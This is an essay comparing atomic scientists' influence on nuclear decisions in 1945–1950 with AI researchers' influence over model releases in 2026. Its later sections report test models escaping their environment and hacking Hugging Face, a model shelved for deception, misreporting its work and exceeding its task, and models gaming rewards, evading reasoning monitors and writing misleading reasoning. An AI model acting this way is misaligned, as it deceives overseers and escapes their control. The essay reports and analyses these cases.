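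The scientists also had a standing with the public that they could not have had before Hiroshima. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes an article that called scientists "awesome creatures indeed to have built the bomb". The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who objected that the bill would commit the government to one view of how best to carry out research, according to the Nuclear Museum.

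Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill, and on 20 December a bill by Senator Brien McMahon replaced it, according to the Department of Energy. Groves opposed the new bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and its military presence too small, and he did not want civilians to have custody of the weapons. The Senate approved it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The McMahon Act put atomic energy under the five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

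The scientists got only part of what they had campaigned for. Congress kept strict controls on atomic information and added a committee through which the military could advise the commission. International control never came about. Even their main victory, civilian control, was smaller than it sounded, since the May–Johnson bill had also provided for it, as the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out. The dispute was over how much influence the army would have behind the civilians in charge.

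The scientists also had help in defeating the May–Johnson bill. Several legislators joined them, and many Americans thought that continued military control was contrary to the country's traditions. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that Congress, and eventually Truman, rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists had pushed particularly hard. This is good evidence that they helped, but not that they would have succeeded without allies in Congress. Groves, at least, gave them plenty of credit, since he suspected that Szilard had written the Act.

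In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen recommends the atomic scientists' example to AI developers. He believes the controls those scientists fostered, including later test bans and arms agreements, helped prevent any further use of nuclear weapons in war. The McMahon Act alone did much less to restrain weapons. Within four years of its passage, Truman had ordered the civilian commission it created to work on a far more powerful bomb.

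### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Act had also created the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, who advised the commission. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The commission then asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super".

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the bomb's power is limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry. The committee expected a blast hundreds of times larger than those of existing bombs.

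The committee met on 29 and 30 October. Unlike the Scientific Panel in 1945, its members were well briefed. They first heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official, the commission's intelligence staff and Admiral Parsons, one of the wartime planners at Los Alamos.

All eight General Advisory Committee members present declined to endorse the project to build the Super. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) recommended intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and studying how to produce more fissionable material, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general. It also gave a concerted effort a "better than even chance" of producing the Super within five years. But only a full test could show whether the bomb worked, which meant the country would have to build one to find out.

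The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build it, because its only purpose was to devastate vast areas and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought it highly probable that the United States could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

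Oppenheimer later described this advice as milder than it was. In the 1954 testimony printed in TIME's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he said the members had told the commission their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Under questioning, he conceded that the statement he had signed opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort.

In 1949, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant advised the government not to build the hydrogen bomb. They had offered no such opposition in 1945, when they agreed with officials about using the atomic bomb.

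### How Truman came to overrule them

The five commissioners were split in the memorandum that the commission sent Truman with the committee's report (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, and two colleagues advised against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to try secret arms control talks with Moscow first and, if those failed, to develop the bomb provided the military agreed.

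The memorandum warned Truman that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, which he might not get unless its leaders understood and supported the policy. The objectors of 1945 had little work left to withhold, but a hydrogen bomb would need years of new physics. The threat was still weak, because other scientists were eager to do the work. The commissioners reported that several had become "missionaries for the project". Members of Congress had just returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic about starting immediately. Senator McMahon, who chaired their committee and had been the scientists' ally in 1946, was now pressing Truman for a crash programme.

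The other side had serious arguments. Dean thought a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake western Europe's confidence. Strauss told Truman that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy" (*Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Atomic Archive). The Joint Chiefs argued that the Soviets would not hesitate to build the weapon. They also complained that the scientists had overstepped their jurisdiction by suggesting strategy, according to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Byrnes had said much the same about Szilard, but Szilard had come uninvited, whereas the commission had asked the committee for its opinion.

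Truman appointed Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Lilienthal opposed the bomb, Johnson favoured it and Acheson was undecided. According to Oxford University Press's blog, Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' recommendation straight to Truman without going through the other two. When the three men met Truman on 31 January 1950, he had already made up his mind. He asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?", and the meeting ended after seven minutes, by Lilienthal's timing.

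Truman had complained of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he never had much doubt. His public statement said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he ordered a study of whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible and asked officials to release no further information about it.

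Some officials worried that such a study would commit the country to the bomb. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes a passage on whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, had made a similar point in November, writing that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. According to The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March.

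### Obstruction, disagreement or division?

Officials blocked the messages of the 1945 objectors, but the advisers of 1949 lost even though their report reached Truman. They had a legal right to advise, full briefings, and three months before he decided, and the commission sent him their report directly. The government also had no finished weapon yet, so the momentum that made the first bomb hard to hold back had barely begun. Their defeat is the best available evidence that Szilard's petition would have failed even if officials had let it through.

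The comparison is limited because the Soviet test gave Truman a reason to go ahead that had no equivalent in 1945. The structure also still worked against the scientists, since Johnson could bypass his colleagues and the debate stayed secret. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, treats it as an argument inside the government, where the scientists could not appeal to the public as they had in 1946. It is far from clear that an appeal would have helped them so soon after the Soviet test.

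Division among the scientists is a poor explanation by itself, because they were also divided in 1946, when junior scientists helped to defeat the May–Johnson bill even though Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer had accepted it. But division probably weakens scientists' influence more when a few officials decide in private. For the hydrogen bomb, Truman needed only enough physicists to build it and a few respected ones to assure him that it was worth trying. Members of Congress facing a public campaign had more reason to care that, by the Nuclear Museum's account, the vast majority of Manhattan Project scientists opposed May–Johnson.

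Robert Gilpin's 1962 book, discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, sorts the atomic scientists into three schools of thought: control, finite containment and infinite containment. Only the control school descended from the Franck Report. If Gilpin is right, the scientists disagreed about goals as well as tactics, so better organisation would not have produced a single scientific position.

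Of these causes, disagreement with the officials fits the three episodes best. In 1945 and 1949, the objectors asked the government to give up or delay a weapon that its leaders thought they needed, and the objectors lost. In 1946 they asked for different managers and freer research, and the country would have kept its bombs whichever bill passed. Their one demand that year that would have limited American weapons, international control, also failed.

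But officials had thought less about the question in 1945 than in 1949. Truman had the committee's reasoning in writing before he rejected it in 1950. In 1945, most officials had heard the objectors' case only in summary, and they had assumed for years that they would use the bomb. If they had heard the full case, they might have had to defend that assumption. Given what Byrnes and Stimson wanted from the bomb, officials would probably still have used it, perhaps after a warning.

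The officials' aims mattered most in 1945. Secrecy came next, mainly because it left the scientists nobody else to appeal to, and less because it kept them ignorant. Lateness further weakened the scientists' already weak position. Groves's handling of the petition probably mattered least, since even prompt delivery would have brought it to men who had already rejected a similar case.

### Do you have to be the decision-maker?

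In a report on how Szilard and Bohr tried to influence nuclear policy, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. They argue that prestige, expertise, access and sound arguments are not enough, even in combination. An adviser who understands how high-level decisions work has a better chance, they allow, but he still depends on the judgement of those in power, which can be capricious.

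The defeat of 1949 supports them, since the committee had all four of the advantages they list. So does the sparing of Kyoto, which Stimson ordered. Lerangis develops the argument in *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021) by comparing Szilard with Vannevar Bush. In 1940 Bush wanted a new agency for wartime research that would report directly to the president. He first won over people in the military, Congress and the administration, above all Roosevelt's closest aide, Harry Hopkins. Roosevelt then approved the agency in less than ten minutes. Once in charge, Bush told Lawrence that he was "running the show" and that complaints must go through the proper procedure.

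But Bush still had to persuade Roosevelt, who made the decision, and the thesis is that such persuasion is unreliable. He succeeded partly because he offered Roosevelt something useful in a coming war, and because he left policy questions to generals and statesmen, while Szilard wanted a say in them. Bush's career shows how a scientist could gain authority over research, but it gives less guidance to one who wants to stop a weapon.

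The expansion of American bomb research in 1941 is another awkward case. Ord credits lobbying by Lawrence and Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme. Lerangis says that Bush dismissed such appeals and acted only when a British report reached him through official channels. On either account, scientists with no authority over American policy greatly changed it by telling officials that a decisive weapon was within reach.

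The 1946 campaign is harder to fit to the thesis. The thesis must cover it at least partly, because Burja and Lerangis include postwar control of nuclear technology among the things the scientists failed to influence. Lerangis concedes that the campaign worked "to an extent", but stresses that control went to civilians and not to scientists. That is true, but most of the campaigners had asked for civilian control and were not trying to govern. The campaign also shows that decision-makers can lose. Truman had backed the May–Johnson bill and Groves had testified for it, but Truman had to abandon it within months.

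One success does not refute a claim about what works reliably. But the word "reliably" makes the claim close to a truism, since anyone who has to persuade someone else can fail. The claim is more informative if we limit it to decisions that a few officials make in secret, where those who lose the argument cannot appeal to a legislature or the public. The decisions of 1945 and 1950 were both of this kind.

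Even the narrower version has exceptions. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued against biological weapons to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, before Nixon renounced them in 1969. Meselson had no authority to make the decision himself. But he had an advantage Szilard never had, because many officials already thought the weapons he opposed had little military use.

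## How much say do AI researchers have over the release of a model?

If Burja and Lerangis are right that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it, few AI researchers can count on affecting the release of a model, the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, executives decide whether, when and to whom to release a model. Researchers build the models, test them and advise. But their employers still need their work, which was no longer true for most of the Chicago scientists by 1945. In 2026 many AI researchers called publicly for caution, and that September OpenAI cancelled the launch of a major model. It is not clear that their calls led to the cancellation.

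### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the final decision on all deployments and allows them to accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results for each release that the framework covers and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group's recommendation, since the group has no power to "filibuster". The group's position resembles that of the Scientific Panel in 1945, although the group advises repeatedly and the Panel gave its view on first use only once.

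At OpenAI, only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it has a Safety and Security Committee for that purpose. The company made this committee independent in 2024, with Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. So one researcher led a body with something close to a veto, but he was an outside director, not an employee. The committee also relied on the company's leadership to brief it on safety tests, which gave the executives some of the control over information that Groves had.

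Ordinary employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and they can report violations of the framework. That is more than anyone at the Met Lab could request. These details may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI also reorganised the people who produce the evidence. In July 2026 its head of safety left, and the company placed his department under a vice president for research and safety. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that this would give safety engineers an earlier say in launches, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). From outside, it is hard to tell whether safety researchers gained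 or lost influence.

Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's rules gave an ordinary researcher a veto over a model's release. At Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers and the maker of the Claude models, the policy of October 2024 left the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder. They had to inform the board and an outside trust before going ahead. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval to corporate bodies such as the laboratory's own safety councils.

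Scientists and decision-makers are less separate than they were in 1945, since Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were researchers before they ran companies. But Oppenheimer's example suggests this may not help dissenters much, because he was a scientist with authority and used it to discourage Szilard's petition.

### Scarce researchers and the letter of 2023

Researchers have informal power mainly because they are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their top researchers.

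A researcher who leaves can also join a competitor, so the employer loses the work and a rival gains it. The atomic scientists couldn't do this, because nobody else could lawfully employ them to build a bomb. Threatening to join a competitor may work well for a researcher who wants one company to change its policy. But carrying out the threat would speed up the competitor, which defeats the purpose if the researcher wants the whole industry to slow down. The threat is also strongest from researchers who make models more capable, and they are not necessarily the people who judge whether a model is safe.

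On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Altman was back within days.

The letter got a chief executive reinstated but did not restrain the release of any model. The staff had a simple demand and another employer ready to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. It would be harder to get 700 employees to sign a letter asking to delay a product they had spent a year building.

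The episode may have weakened the formal check on releases. The staff defeated the board, the only body that could overrule the chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats. Any director thinking of reversing one of his decisions now has to consider whether the employees would side with him again.

### A letter the executives could sign

The next big letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July 2026. In it, employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves and that progress could then outrun human control. One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open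 Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 a day after it came out.

Several of the signers ran the companies or their research, whereas nobody in Groves's position signed the Franck Report. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, name Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory among them.

The executives could sign the letter because it required little of them. Zvi points out that the signers wanted mechanisms for a future slowdown and did not call for one now. He admires the wording because it let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. It also meant that no company had to hold anything back. The signers wrote that they had turned to the government because each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

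OpenAI said it agreed about potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", and Meta declined to comment. Altman said in an interview the same day that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to adapt.

The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of an incident OpenAI had disclosed the week before, in which two of its test models escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Some executives had also been moving in this direction already. Anthropic had said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or pause.

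OpenAI did slow down in August, but it gave other reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. For two weeks the company paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's vice president for research and safety said the company's researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

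On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI began the rollout two days later and said it had built in the safeguards. The test results had caused some delay, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it.

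### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the costly first phase of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

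Several colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger also said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced similar fears, and six employees at the leading companies told the newspaper that workers were urging their executives to pause development.

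Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had no such effect, because the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Coxon's explanation reached his own colleagues within hours and members of Congress within days. Zvi mentions that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, so it is hard to accuse him of speaking out for money.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay that said, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but probably less than it seems. On 31 August, eight days before he left, Anthropic had already called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development, so he did not give its executives the idea, though he may have made them speak sooner or more plainly.

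Coxon accepted that his resignation would not slow the race. The executives were each willing to slow down, but only if the others did. In November Anthropic had a new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the market and listed its shares on the stock exchange.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users what work it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that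 the model scored worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

Researchers affected this decision mainly by doing their ordinary work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI abandoned the launch after its researchers flagged the behaviour during testing. Neither Jain nor the press accounts mention a petition or a threat to resign. Public alarm may also have made the executives more willing to act on the results, since releasing a model known to be more deceptive would have been embarrassing. The decision came less than three weeks after Coxon's resignation and days after OpenAI paused some training because of further incidents.

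The case also shows how testing can help cautious researchers in a way it could not in 1945. The test in New Mexico could show only whether the bomb worked. OpenAI's tests also measured whether the model behaved well, and a bad result gave the executives a reason to wait that they already accepted, because a model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a risk. Unlike Szilard and Franck, the safety staff did not have to persuade decision-makers to give up something they wanted.

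OpenAI held back only briefly. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an update. By then OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the shelved generation.

It is uncertain how far GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the problem. In its safety report, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a fault similar to the first of these. The published results don't compare GPT-6.2 directly with GPT-6.1, so it may still be a clear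 improvement.

### Where staff pressure has worked better

Staff have a stronger claim to have changed their companies' politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

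OpenAI disagrees with this account. A spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was good, but that the company based its positions on what it saw in its technology and how fast that was advancing. Curi also describes a political reason, that companies now expect some regulation and would rather shape it than fight it. OpenAI does not tolerate every kind of dissent, since on 1 October it dismissed three employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

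Brockman's donation is the clearest case of staff influence, because researchers had criticised that group specifically and he then dropped the payment. The policy changes have too many plausible causes for anyone to attribute them mainly to staff. In both cases, the companies gave up much less than they would by withholding their best model. Similarly, the atomic scientists helped defeat the May–Johnson bill in 1946 but got no limit on American weapons.

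### The November debate

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, but it gives no figures like those from Daniels's poll at the Met Lab, so "many" could mean a majority or a minority.

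The employees worry about whether they can control the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round safety measures. Researchers used to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model wrote before acting. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models now show less of that reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version of it.

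Some of those insiders think researchers can solve these problems, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A middle proposal is to stop releasing the strongest models publicly and keep them for the company's own use (internal deployment). Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

The companies replied that they were already being careful. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

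Anthropic has a good point there, although it suits a company that wants to keep selling its models. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, likewise treats internal deployment as a stage that needs its own alignment tests and monitoring. In September, Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it had "an extremely high bar" when it shipped them to users (quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). If the bar is lower for internal use, the company could keep using models that worry its researchers, even if the researchers win every argument over release.

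### Commercial momentum

The officials of 1945 had a war to end and feared an investigation if the bomb failed, but nobody expected the bomb to pay for itself. AI companies have to satisfy investors, and a model earns nothing from customers until it is released. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until the following year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's listing.

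In one way, holding back a model is easier than holding back the bomb was. The bomb was scheduled for a few attacks within days of each other, and officials thought that any delay might mean more soldiers' deaths. AI companies release models every few months, so a company that skips one loses some sales but little of the research, which it can use in the next. Objectors also get another chance with each release. But skipping one model when so little is lost does not show that a company would give up the whole line, as the 50 days between the two Astra announcements suggest.

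Rivals put more pressure on AI companies now than they put on the Allies in 1945. By then the Allies knew that there was no German bomb to beat, but OpenAI has competitors that sell to the same customers. Google released new models around the same time as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Chinese companies have competitive models too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost.

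Anthropic changed its rules because of this kind of pressure. In 2023 it had promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the promise, and that its new policy was not to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual defence is that if a careful company pauses alone, it may only let a careless one take the lead. That could well be true, but the change also left Anthropic's staff without a firm commitment they could hold the company to. In November its spokesperson said only that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

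OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower exception for competition. If a rival releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The companies could in principle agree to slow down together, which Coxon, Amodei and Altman all said they wanted. But two people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared such an agreement would break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Truman faced no such obstacle when he halted the atomic bombing. Altman can stop a release at OpenAI, but Anthropic and Google would still be free to go ahead. Competition with them makes Altman anxious to keep his best researchers, which gives those researchers influence over OpenAI, but it also limits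 what OpenAI can safely concede to them.

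## What do AI companies' secrecy rules do to internal dissent?

AI companies compete for researchers, so they have a reason to tolerate criticism from their own staff. On 11 September 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. The day before, his colleague Mikita Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Three weeks later OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled "sensitive information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

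OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with the three researchers' opinions. Whether or not its explanation is true, it illustrates how dissent is limited in practice at an AI company. Staff can usually tell the public what they think, but they need the company's permission to show the evidence.

### Silence agreements and what replaced them

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its terms allowed it to take back equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he risked losing nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The company backed down after press coverage. Altman later said it had removed both the demand for this promise and the power to take back equity (The Decoder, *OpenAI gives US government early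 access to new frontier AI models*).

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public "after other processes have failed". OpenAI still treats unauthorised sharing as grounds for dismissal.

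The army had harsher penalties in 1945 than AI companies have now. Groves considered interning Szilard and charging him with espionage, while an AI company can dismiss a researcher or sue. The bomb's existence was also secret, so a scientist could not publish even an opinion about it.

AI companies also seem to tell their researchers more than Groves told most of his workers. Balesni raised his objection to a new kind of model in an internal channel with about two dozen staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This is weak evidence about the rest of the company, since its model designs are among its most closely guarded secrets. But it suggests that the strictest barrier separates the company from outsiders, much as the army's travel rules separated Chicago from Los Alamos.

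### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three researchers had been arguing that people should remain able to read a model's reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes AI employees discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sending him a copy.

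OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conduct a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and had assigned Korbak to work with the nonprofit. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, so Korbak had his own reason to be in touch with him. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system, Slack, and on the encrypted app Signal.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings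 and dismissed them.

OpenAI's research leaders defended the firing of the three researchers in a 9 October statement, reproduced by Financial Express. They said that the three had broken clear policies, that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company had earlier claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. It did not say what information the researchers had allegedly shared.

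The researchers deny leaking anything, and so does Greenblatt. They say they never got a written explanation, and they recall being given different reasons. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, and she says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. She also said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

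The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the differing reasons were probably pretexts. His suspicion is fair, but a leak inquiry could easily turn up different faults in different people. The timing slightly favors OpenAI, which had tolerated weeks of public criticism and acted only after a leak about a design that competitors would want to copy. But the three had been arguing against designs of that kind, so OpenAI had an interest in ending the argument as well as in protecting its secrets. Outsiders can't settle the question, because most of the evidence is information that OpenAI wants to keep confidential.

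Other employees may be more cautious now, whatever OpenAI's motive was. In an open letter to the board and the company's safety bodies, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew which contacts with outside experts were allowed. The three are parties to the dispute, but their claim is plausible, because anyone at OpenAI who works with outside evaluators has seen a colleague who did the same work lose their job without a full public explanation.

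In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The army also struggled to tell dissent from a security breach, and it suspected both Szilard and Rotblat. But unlike Rotblat, the three people from OpenAI could publish their side of the story within days.

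### Reporting a danger to the authorities

The atomic scientists could lawfully bypass the army only by appealing to the president. AI staff have several ways to bypass their employers, though each has gaps.

| Rules | Who is protected | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general labour law | All employees, but not contractors | Violations of any law, including the safety duties in SB 53 | In force |
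| SB 53, California's law on frontier AI | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk" | In force since January 2026 |
| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Dangers to public safety, public health or national security, breaches of federal AI law, and security weaknesses | Still a bill in November 2026 |
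| The EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Violations of the EU's AI Act | Applies to such reports since August 2026 |

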